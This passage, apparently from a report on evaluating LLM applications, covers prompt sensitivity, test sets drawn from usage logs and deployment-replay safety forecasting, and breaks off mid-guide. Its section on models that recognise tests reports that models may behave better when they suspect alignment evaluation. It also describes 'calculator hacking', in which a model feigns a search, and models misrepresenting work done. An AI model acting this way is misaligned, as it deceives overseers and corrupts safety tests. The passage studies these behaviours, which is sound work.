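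Offline tests give the tester much more control than studies with real users. A tester can change one line of a prompt, keep everything else fixed and attribute any difference in the results to that line. A randomised trial can show that a whole product helped or harmed people, but it can't separate the effects of the model, the system prompt and the screen design unless it varies each one independently.

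Paying participants isn't always the main expense. Paying the 1,298 people in the Oxford study £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting the work of seven doctors and the people who built and ran the study. Longer trials need far more resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Even automated tests of a website are slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, one pass through the 28,659 items in their six general benchmarks would take nearly 24 days, so they used a shortened set of 858.

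Field tests can also expose private information or put people at risk. Wang, Ho and Koyejo let ChatGPT users choose whether to share their stored memories, and offered $0.40 to those who did. They want companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic profiles that resemble those of real users. Safety precautions add to the cost of tests with patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a doctor supervised the AI's conversations with patients in real time.

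Researchers can rarely repeat a field test exactly. Users' histories grow, and companies often update their products without notice, which *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes as a moving target. An offline test of a downloaded model avoids both problems. But a repeatable offline score can still predict users' experience poorly, as the MedQA results show.

These costs make it impractical to test every model and prompt with people. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) treats offline tests with simulated users as "necessary but insufficient" checks before a study with real users. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and both easy and hard cases. Testers should report whether the ranking stays the same with people. If the ranking changes, testers have little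 reason to trust the simulated ranking on the tasks that people didn't repeat.

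## Interviews and case reports from application teams

Few product teams could run a trial with hundreds of people every time they change a prompt or model, so they need quicker ways to decide. Interviews show how some teams do this. A few teams have also published cases in which a different prompt changed a score or ranking, with enough detail to see why.

### How product teams test

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models. They were researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, at organisations of fewer than five to more than 500 people. Their products included a system that transcribes clinical conversations, voice assistants for cars and a tool for analysing legal documents. Most used existing models through an API, so they were testing a model together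 with its prompts, retrieved documents and screen design.

| Method | Interviewees who used it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from users | 17 | Thumbs up or down inside the product |
| Review by experts | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | An LLM judge checking answers against retrieved documents |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying prompts by hand to see what goes wrong |

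Vibe checks can be methodical. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded a mark out of ten in a spreadsheet. Another interviewee first tried prompts by hand, then generated answers with different models, system prompts and temperatures for users to rate.

Seven interviewees consulted public benchmarks or leaderboards, mainly to shortlist models. None ran a suite such as MMLU to evaluate a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". The study's summary table attributes that phrase to practitioners in general, but one quotation doesn't show that the view is widespread. The complaint is that benchmarks consist of narrow tasks with clear answers, while these products handle open-ended requests on which users can reasonably disagree. Leaderboards can still help teams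 shortlist models by showing which ones are far behind.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studied how people test models informally and found that they check for most of the qualities they say benchmarks miss. This shows what people want to know about a model, but not whether their own checks predict its performance better than benchmarks do.

Some practitioners object to any test without a realistic setting. In Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026), a developer advocate argues that asking a model to recommend a web framework in an empty chat shows only its default. The model will probably recommend React, but in a project full of files for Svelte, a rival framework, it will recommend Svelte. The article offers this as an illustration and has no data of its own. An empty chat is also realistic for a developer who hasn't started the project yet.

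### Scores that do not say what to change

Van der Maden and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

Some feedback was too general to identify the cause of a problem. One tester told the makers of a training chatbot that it seemed patronising. The team accepted this, but the cause could have been the tone set by the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

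A precise score can be just as hard to use. Suppose the planetarium's assistant answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly. The score is the same whether the software retrieved the chart for the wrong evening, the two-sentence limit cut out necessary details, or the model misread the children's spelling. An interviewee whose product scored 4.6 out of ten had this problem, and another described failures that came from a combination of six components.

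Other teams lacked a rule for acting on the score. One measured groundedness, which is how far the retrieved documents support an answer. When an interviewee asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the score was bad, nobody answered. The company hadn't decided what score was acceptable, so tracing the error to a component wouldn't have settled the question.

One interviewee described a method that avoided part of the problem. The team lists what the product must not do, turns the list into requirements and links every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product broke, though not necessarily which component was responsible. Van der Maden and colleagues also advise changing one component at a time. That works well when components act independently, but it can miss an improvement that needs two changes together, such as a longer retrieved passage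 and a prompt that tells the model how to use it.

The figure of 17 out of 19 describes the people interviewed, not the industry. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% interval of about 69% to 97%. But the researchers found the interviewees through professional networks, social media and conferences, which may favour people already interested in evaluation and miss teams that have given up on it. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and record what people said they did. An earlier study at Microsoft, which the paper summarises, had 332 survey responses as well as 26 interviews. It found that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and that manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort, but it covers a single company.

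### From eight correct answers to none

A case from PayPal shows how a prompt can produce a low score that is weak evidence of a model's judgement. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a system that simulates how people will react to a new product or policy and then recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate.

One application team tested three sets of model weights on the same 11 cases with the same scoring program. With the product's own prompt, the models got six to eight cases right (54.5% to 72.7%). With a generic prompt, accuracy fell sharply. A version of Qwen3-32B that the team had fine-tuned (trained further on examples for this product) dropped from eight correct answers to none.

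The models had started giving answers such as "delay_release", "proceed_with_mitigations" and "rollback", which aren't among the five permitted actions. The scoring program accepts only exact matches, so:

```
Accuracy = share of answers in the required format × accuracy among those answers
```

If only 20% of the answers are in the required format, accuracy can't exceed 20%, however good the model's judgement is. Khedar and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's fall to its training, which tied its answer format closely to the product's prompt. That model did best of the three with the product's prompt and worst with the generic one.

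A more forgiving scoring program could have counted "delay_release" as "delay", so part of the collapse is a scoring artifact like those in the rewording experiments. Strict marking is still reasonable for this product, because software that expects one of five words would reject the same answer. But the product never sends the generic prompt, so the score of zero doesn't reflect what its users would experience. The result is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model for one product and then tests it with a standard public harness, because the test could make a useful model look incapable.

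With only 11 cases, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 43% to 90% for eight correct and 0% to about 26% for none correct. Since all eight changes went in the same direction, chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but the true size of the fall could be far from 73 points. With the product's prompt, the best and worst models differed by only two cases, which is too few to rank them.

### Defining the answers

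Khedar and colleagues ran a larger test on 50 real decisions, such as YouTube's removal of public dislike counts. They compared the product's prompt with a version that also defined the five actions and discouraged hedging:

| Model | Product's prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 62% | 78% |
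| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 54% | 40% |

The fine-tuned model was significantly better than all three commercial models with the original prompt, but didn't differ significantly from any of them when the prompt included definitions. A company that tested only the original prompt could have concluded that fine-tuning was necessary, even though adding a paragraph of definitions achieved much of the same gain. The definitions didn't help every model. Qwen3-8B performed worse with them, although the drop was not statistically significant.

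The commercial models scored low even though their answers were in a valid format. These models chose "mitigate" far too often. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 36 of the 50 cases, although it was correct in only ten. When given definitions of the labels, it chose "mitigate" in 16 cases. The label means that the organisation kept its decision but added safeguards, which a model could hardly infer from the word alone.

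The accuracy figures are less reliable than the finding that definitions matter. The authors assigned the labels in a single pass with help from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models they tested. That model also scored 68% in one session and 80% in another under nominally identical conditions, a difference as large as the gap between it and Claude Sonnet 5.

The models may also have known what happened, since all the cases were public events from 2015 to 2024. Given only the definitions and the title of each case, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84%. Some titles in the published list reveal the answer, such as "Apple HomePod — Postpone the December Launch". If the models saw those titles, that part of the study to some extent measured how well they could match a known outcome to a label.

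### General advice that helps one task and hurts another

Adding instructions can also lower a score. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested common prompt improvements on two small open models. The three tasks, each with 30 cases, were to extract data from text as JSON (a format that other software can read), to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them, and to follow instructions about length, layout and when to refuse.

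The baseline was a prompt written for the task. Commey added a short line about following instructions, a set of general rules, or a full "improved" system prompt. A final version added general guidance but told the model to keep to the task's format and sources. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check:

| Model and task | Baseline | Short line | General rules | Full system prompt | Guidance that protects the task |
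|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

Qwen's score on document questions fell from 26 to 9 after the general rules were added, the largest loss of all. The same rules raised its extraction score by 18 cases and Llama's document score by three. Even with a single model, no version was best for every task. Differences of three or four cases could easily disappear with another set of 30 cases.

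Qwen could answer a document question correctly and still fail it by leaving out a citation. The program checked for citation marks, expected words and, when the documents held no answer, the required response. A missing citation is a real failure in a product that promises citations, but it doesn't show that the rules made Qwen worse at understanding documents.

Whether the improved prompt helps or hurts extraction depends heavily on the marking rule. In an earlier version of the experiment, Llama passed all 20 hand-written cases with the baseline prompt and 18 with the improved one. The later test kept those cases and added ten, yet Llama passed none with the baseline and 28 with the full system prompt. The most likely reason is that Commey now required the entire reply to be valid JSON, and replies to the baseline prompt often had formatting marks or an explanation around the data.

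Commey wrote the prompts, cases and checks alone, generated the extra cases from templates and ran each case once per prompt. Both models are small and old by current standards. The study is a good reason to retest a product after editing its prompt, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular edit will help a 2026 model.

### Three prompts for a German benchmark

The prompt had a smaller effect in a benchmark for German public administration. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics, all in German. They work at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, and built the benchmark because most existing ones are in English and draw on American material. Their scoring reflects the intended use, so a summary in the wrong language, for example, counts against a model even if its content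 is correct.

To check their prompts, the researchers reran 15 of the models on 850 summaries of EU legal texts, using three different prompts. The first was generic. The second was the benchmark's own and told the model to act as an adviser specialising in legal texts. The third asked for four specific sections. The paper prints the generic prompt as "Translate the following text", presumably a mistake for "summarise", since the models scored nearly as high with it as with the others.

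Average scores rose from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.681 and 0.694 with the two more specific prompts. Part of that gain may come from the four sections, which copied the layout of the reference summaries. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.683, so two prompts put about 16% of model pairs in opposite orders:

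| Prompts compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic and benchmark's own | 0.695 | 16 |
| Benchmark's own and specific | 0.581 | 22 |
| Generic and specific | 0.771 | 12 |

Individual models moved by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the table, where scores were close together. The strongest and weakest groups stayed the same. An office could use any of the three prompts to rule out the weakest models, but it shouldn't rely on a single prompt to choose between two mid-table models.

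Some of the reordering may be due to chance. Dalerci and colleagues didn't report a rerun of the 15 models with an unchanged prompt, which would show how many pairs swap places by chance. In the full summarisation test, only 7 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

The choice of documents also changed the models' rankings. Dalerci and colleagues ranked all 39 models twice, once using only public datasets and once including the team's own. Between the two rankings, 31% of the models moved at least five places for summarisation and 41% did for question answering. Noise accounts for some of this movement, because some of the team's datasets have as few as 40 items but count as much as the large ones.

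### What a published case can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and saved replies can show how. The invalid action names in Augur and the text around Commey's JSON are good evidence of this kind. Other teams can check their own products for the same faults without knowing how common they are.

Published cases are a poor guide to how common a problem is because surprising results are more likely to be published. Suppose 1,000 teams each try a second prompt and 20 see their scores collapse. If ten of those 20 publish their results but only five of the other 980 do, two thirds of the published reports will describe a collapse that happened to 2% of teams. This bias is less likely to affect MÖVE because its prompt check was one of several routine checks on the benchmark, but it covers only one task and one dataset.

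Selection can also hide failures. A team that has used only one prompt can't discover that another would have reversed its conclusion, and a company may not want to publish a fault in its product. To estimate how often prompts change a team's decision, researchers would have to choose a sample of applications before seeing any results and try the same kinds of prompt change on each.

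## Test sets drawn from records of real use

A company whose product is already in use can test a new model or prompt on recorded user requests instead of inventing its own. Researchers can do the same with public collections of conversations. But raw logs contain spam, private details and requests that are hard to grade, and filtering these out can make the test less like ordinary use.

### From a log to a test set

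Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, tested whether models favour one side when they help people write about political issues. They took the first message of each conversation in five collections, including WildChat, and narrowed these down in stages:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| First messages | 1.77 million |
| In English and not obviously about something else, such as coding | 408,100 |
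| About a political issue | 32,100 |
| Asking for help with writing | 8,700 |
| Distinct templates | 3,916 |

The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out the political messages and the writing requests, after checking it against samples they had labelled by hand. Four graduate students then made the templates by removing each request's subject and any sign of an opinion. They left everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes, so one template reads "write me a poeem about", followed by a gap.

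To find subjects for the gap, the researchers used a program to group the political messages by similarity. It put 19,600 of them into 396 clusters of at least 15 messages and left out the other 39%, which tended to exclude unusual issues. The researchers discarded clusters of spam, very toxic messages and the like, and drew one issue from each of the 212 that remained. Each issue has a neutral, positive and negative version. Combining every version with each of the 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts.

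Because every issue appears in the same templates, differences between issues can't come from the wording of the templates. In a test with 1,000 of the templates, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its replies on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues. On the other 32, none of the five possible stances made up half of the replies, so a tester who tried one template once could easily get an unrepresentative result.

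However, the set no longer shows how often people make each request. The students produced 5,362 templates, but the final set keeps only one copy of each, so a common wording counts no more than a rare one. Some combinations are also improbable, such as "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the Holocaust. IssueBench can show which way a model leans across many realistic wordings, but not what share of the texts it writes for real users leans that way.

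### Selecting difficult requests

Two other test sets select requests hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones. The first, *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), draws on a million WildChat conversations. The researchers dropped requests of fewer than ten or more than 3,000 tokens, conversations of more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three models then rated the difficulty of each request, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest and kept 1,024 after a manual review.

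The second set is Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts that weren't in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. They used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, including complexity, specificity and a need for expert knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five. They then chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

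A child's request at the planetarium, "is that mars", would fail WildBench's length rule and most of Arena-Hard's quality checks. A random sample of only one request in a thousand would still resemble the log, but these rules remove some kinds of request more than others. Lin and colleagues sampled WildBench to have a similar mix of tasks to WildChat, but they had already removed the easy requests, so WildBench can match WildChat in topic but not in difficulty. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each topic it uses, however popular the topic is, and by Lin and colleagues' count more than 57% of its prompts concern coding and debugging.

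Li and colleagues tested whether such filtering helps. They made one set of 250 prompts by applying their method to WildChat and another by drawing 250 WildChat prompts at random. Model rankings on the filtered set had a 0.915 correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's votes, compared with 0.455 for the random set.

This is a good argument for filtering if the aim is to reproduce that ranking cheaply. But the random prompts still separated 75.6% of model pairs clearly, compared with 86.7% for the filtered ones. The random prompts therefore often ranked models clearly but in a different order from the voters, which random noise can't easily explain. Models may actually rank differently on WildChat's everyday requests, or the LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may score answers to easy requests differently from people. Random prompts from Chatbot Arena also did worse than Arena-Hard,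 even though people had voted on prompts of that kind, which points to the judge. A company should check its judge against people on ordinary requests before deciding that those requests are no use for comparing models.

### Requests that depend on files and tools

Requests to agents are harder to reuse because they often refer to files that existed only at the time. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *RealClawBench* from 110,170 sessions in which people used OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. They rebuilt the files a task needed, rewrote the request so that it made sense alone, and wrote a program to check the result. They removed tasks that required subjective judgement and ended with 281 tasks.

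RealClawBench also measures how far its test set differs from the log, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The difference was at most 0.045 for task type, number of user turns, available tools and tool calls. In a separate comparison of task categories, RealClawBench was 0.15 away from real OpenClaw use, while SWE-bench, a standard software test, was 0.62 away.

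None of these measures shows how vague or open-ended the original requests were, the features that rewriting and the ban on subjective tasks are most likely to change. Lv and colleagues counted how many of eight explicit details, such as a file path or a stopping point, each instruction contained. RealClawBench averaged 6.37, more than any other benchmark they scored, but this count used the rewritten instructions, so some of that clarity may have come from the researchers rather than the users.

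Removing private information can change a request too. If a visitor asks the planetarium's assistant what she can see tonight from her village, deleting the village's name protects her but makes the question unanswerable. Replacing it with another village at a similar latitude would avoid this. Some companies keep the whole test private instead. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 5,291 tasks from one AI start-up's staff into 852 test items but released only the method, because the sessions contained internal documents.

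A test can also use people's messages unedited. For *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the company behind a scientific agent called K-Dense Web drew 200 sessions at random and used the first message of each, with its attachments. It then dropped 22 sessions that at least one of the nine tested models had not completed, in some cases because a model had refused on safety grounds. As a result, all the models are compared on the same sessions, but the comparison leaves out refusals that a scientist using the product would notice.

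Unedited requests come without an answer key, so Brueckner and colleagues relied on three LLM judges. One ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first and the other two ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Users had sent the requests to K-Dense Web, but the tested models ran without the databases and scientific tools that K-Dense Web gives its own agent.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has used logs to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

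1. Pick a user's message at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and keep everything up to that point.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an LLM judge check the reply for each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour.
4. After the release, use the same judge on real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison directly tests what happens when a tester selects difficult cases. The table shows three of the changes from one model to the next, with rates per 100,000 replies in the last two columns.

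| Behaviour and models | Challenging prompts | Replayed conversations | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 26.1 to 14.3 | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 5.7% | 14.3 to 25.1 | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |

In these examples, failure rates on the challenging prompts were 44 to 208 times as high as in real use. Higher rates are to be expected on such prompts, but they could also get the direction of change wrong. In the first row, the challenging prompts suggested that the newer model was worse, while the replayed conversations correctly showed an improvement. In the last row, both methods were wrong. Among the behaviours that both methods could predict, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations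 got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts.

The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and even a rough forecast would put them in about the right order.

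A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations came closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a company can't know in advance which categories those will be. The team had also revised the replay forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the real rates. The forecasts it registered before the release didn't significantly beat either alternative.

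The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and ChatGPT, rather than to changes in what users asked, so authentic prompts are not enough if the test software differs from the product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

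The log was also limited to users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Each replay produces one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to it. A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

OpenAI has since extended the method to agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by replaying OpenAI employees' work with Codex.

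### When a model can tell that it is being tested

If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, the prompt isn't a neutral way to predict how the model will behave in use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood it was being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to spot, following a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of an interaction and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often the model that produced the record had mentioned in its private reasoning that someone was testing its alignment.

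| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-bench (software) | 100% | 0% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

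A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so unprompted while working. On the mathematics and software tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, so these figures give little reason to doubt its scores there. Tests for scheming are more vulnerable, because a model can behave well whenever it identifies a possible test. OpenAI, in work with Apollo Research, reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has affected the results of alignment tests.

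Newer models may make this harder to manage. OpenAI notes that more capable models seem more aware of their own situation, including whether they are being tested. Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a test could also miss cases, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Realistic prompts remove the clues in the wording that reveal a test. In ordinary chat, that seems to be nearly enough, because GPT-5.2 flagged replayed and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate. An agent has other clues, such as whether its files and tools respond as they should. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be unsafe, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real.

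With a basic imitation, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated record as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the imitation to fool GPT-5.4, so a different model might still detect it.

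Realistic prompts also don't make the judge more accurate, and they rarely include the dangerous situations that safety testers most need to examine. Williams and colleagues still recommend purpose-built tests for those situations.

### People missing from the log

Logs contain only the requests of people who use the product. Some of these users have learned to ask for what it does well, and people who have given up on it or never tried it are missing. A test set drawn from the logs can therefore be biased in favour of the model that the company already uses.

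Suppose 1,000 people each ask the planetarium's assistant a question, and 400 of them misspell it. The current model, A, correctly answers 50% of the misspelt questions and 90% of the others. A rival, B, would correctly answer 80% of each kind. Everyone who gets a wrong answer from A leaves, and the rest come back with another question of the same kind.

| Questions in the log | Share misspelt | Model A's score | Model B's score |
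|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| Second visit | 27% | 79% | 80% |
| Third visit | 17% | 83% | 80% |

If the planetarium builds its test from third visits, it will keep model A, even though model B would have served the original visitors better. The log would also shift in the same direction if people stayed and learned to spell more carefully.

Some evidence suggests that a log from the wrong people can still produce useful forecasts of how a model will behave, though less accurate ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations to predict how often OpenAI's recent models misbehave in ChatGPT. The WildChat users had volunteered to share their conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, the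 WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs.

The old conversations were much less useful for newer kinds of work. For six behaviours linked to agents, such as misrepresenting what work the model had done, Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat is mostly short chats, with few requests for long tasks that use tools. A company will have the same problem when it adds a feature, because its log can't contain requests that people had no reason to make before.

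These results compare two groups of chatbot users, so they can't show how people who quit or never started would differ from either group. Writing prompts from scratch doesn't solve this, since the author still has to guess what those people would ask. A company can at least compare new users' first sessions with regular users' sessions, because new users haven't yet adapted or given up. To learn about people who have never used its chatbot, it has to recruit some of them and let them ask in their own words, as the Oxford team did with members of the public in its medical study.

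## How to build an evaluation set for one application

Logs, experts and recruited users can all supply test questions, but an organisation still has to turn the questions into a test that settles a particular decision. Official guidance helps with parts of this work. NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), released on 30 January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it in a best-practice document, which still linked to the draft version. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

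The network's document assumes that testers will use ready-made tests and doesn't explain how to build one. The TEVV-Athlon draft, on which NIST took comments until 6 October, comes closer to doing so. Its four-stage method starts from an organisation's own goals and produces a set of test events and tools to measure what the organisation cares about. But the method has to suit every kind of AI system, so a team still has many details to settle. This section illustrates those details with an invented example, in which a city wants to put an assistant on its website to advise residents about benefits.

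### 1. State the decision

The city has to decide whether to open the assistant to the public in June. Before testing anything, it writes down two rules:

- It will launch only if the assistant answers at least 80% of the expected messages correctly, which is about what supervisors found when they reviewed calls to the city's phone line.
- The assistant will handle urgent cases only if there is good evidence that at least 90% of them get a safe answer every time.

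Without such rules, the city could end up not knowing what score is acceptable. A team in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews had this problem when it measured groundedness.

The right pass mark depends on who uses the answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who stays involved, but not to work alone. Residents will read the assistant's answers directly, so the city needs a stricter standard than it would for a tool that drafts replies for its advisers.

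Memory use and speed can also affect the choice of model. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared seven open models on accuracy, memory use and speed. The best set-up had a weighted score of 0.776, and a smaller model that needed less memory scored 0.758. A city that had to run the model on its own servers might reasonably choose the smaller one.

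### 2. Describe the users and the costly errors

The city's advisers sort residents' messages into four groups and name the worst likely error in each:

| Group | Share of traffic | Typical message | Worst likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 55% | "i work 12 hrs can i still get help w rent" | Telling an eligible family that it can't claim |
| Documents | 25% | "how do i prove my adress, staying at my sisters" | Asking for the wrong paper, which delays payment |
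| Appeals | 15% | "letter says i was overpaid, how long to argue" | Giving a deadline that is too late |
| Urgent | 5% | "locks getting changed tmrw and ive 2 kids" | Sending the resident to a form that takes ten days |

Opposite errors can have very different consequences. If the assistant wrongly tells someone they are eligible, they waste an afternoon on an application, but if it wrongly tells them they aren't, they may never apply, and the city may never find out about the mistake.

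### 3. Gather items and sort them into groups

The main source is the city's existing web chat, where staff answer residents' questions. The city draws 3,000 messages at random, of which about 150 are urgent. Advisers assign each message to a group, and the shares in the table come from these assignments. The city removes names and addresses but keeps the spelling mistakes. Each item also includes any earlier messages that the assistant would have received.

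Because a log leaves out people who gave up or never tried the chat, the city also asks visitors at a library and a food bank to type their own questions. Advisers add cases that are rare but serious, and the complaints team adds past mistakes.

The city runs these extra items as a separate list, investigates every failure, and leaves them out of the percentage score. Weighting can correct for too many urgent cases in the test, but not for unusually difficult cases within a group. If a third of the appeals items were past mistakes, the appeals score would understate performance in ordinary use.

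The city uses stratified sampling to estimate the score. It draws items at random within each group, in whatever numbers it needs, then weights each group's result by that group's share of traffic. It takes 400 items for the final test and another 200 for development.

### 4. Choose the set-up and freeze it

The developers have 30 versions of the system prompt. Testing all of them on the 200 development items would take 6,000 answers. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that estimates the scores from a small part of such a grid. Its simplest version uses a formula from the statistics of school exams:

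```
Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))
```

Here θ measures how well a template works and β how difficult an item is. A template with θ = 2 has a 73% chance of success on an item with β = 1 and a 27% chance on one with β = 3. The method has three steps:

1. Choose combinations of template and item so that each template, and each item, appears about equally often.
2. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the results.
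3. For each template, combine its real results on the items it was tested on with predicted results on the rest.

With 600 answers, the city could test each prompt on 20 items and each item with three prompts. A plain average over 20 items has a standard error of about 9 points, partly because some prompts happen to get easier items. PromptEval reduces this error by using the other prompts' results to estimate which items are easy. More advanced versions also use the prompts' text or layout, so that results from one prompt help estimate the scores of similar prompts.

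On MMLU, Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates using about as many model answers as it takes to test two templates in full. They needed few answers to estimate the median, but the best and worst templates' scores were harder to estimate, so the method is weakest for a safety assessor who wants the worst-case score.

The formula also assumes that a template that helps with one item helps with all of them, but in Commey's experiments the same rules improved data extraction and damaged answers about documents. The city should therefore use PromptEval to discard weak prompts, then run the last two or three on all 200 development items and compare them group by group. Polo and colleagues' own data support comparing by group. When scores were averaged over all MMLU subjects, the choice of template made relatively little difference and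 Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template, but within a single subject the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart.

After choosing a prompt, the city fixes the model version, reasoning effort, length limit and benefits calculator, and saves a copy of the pages that the assistant searches. It also fixes the date given to the assistant, because an appeal deadline depends on that date. The city then runs the test through the same software that residents will use.

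### 5. Write scoring rules and check the graders

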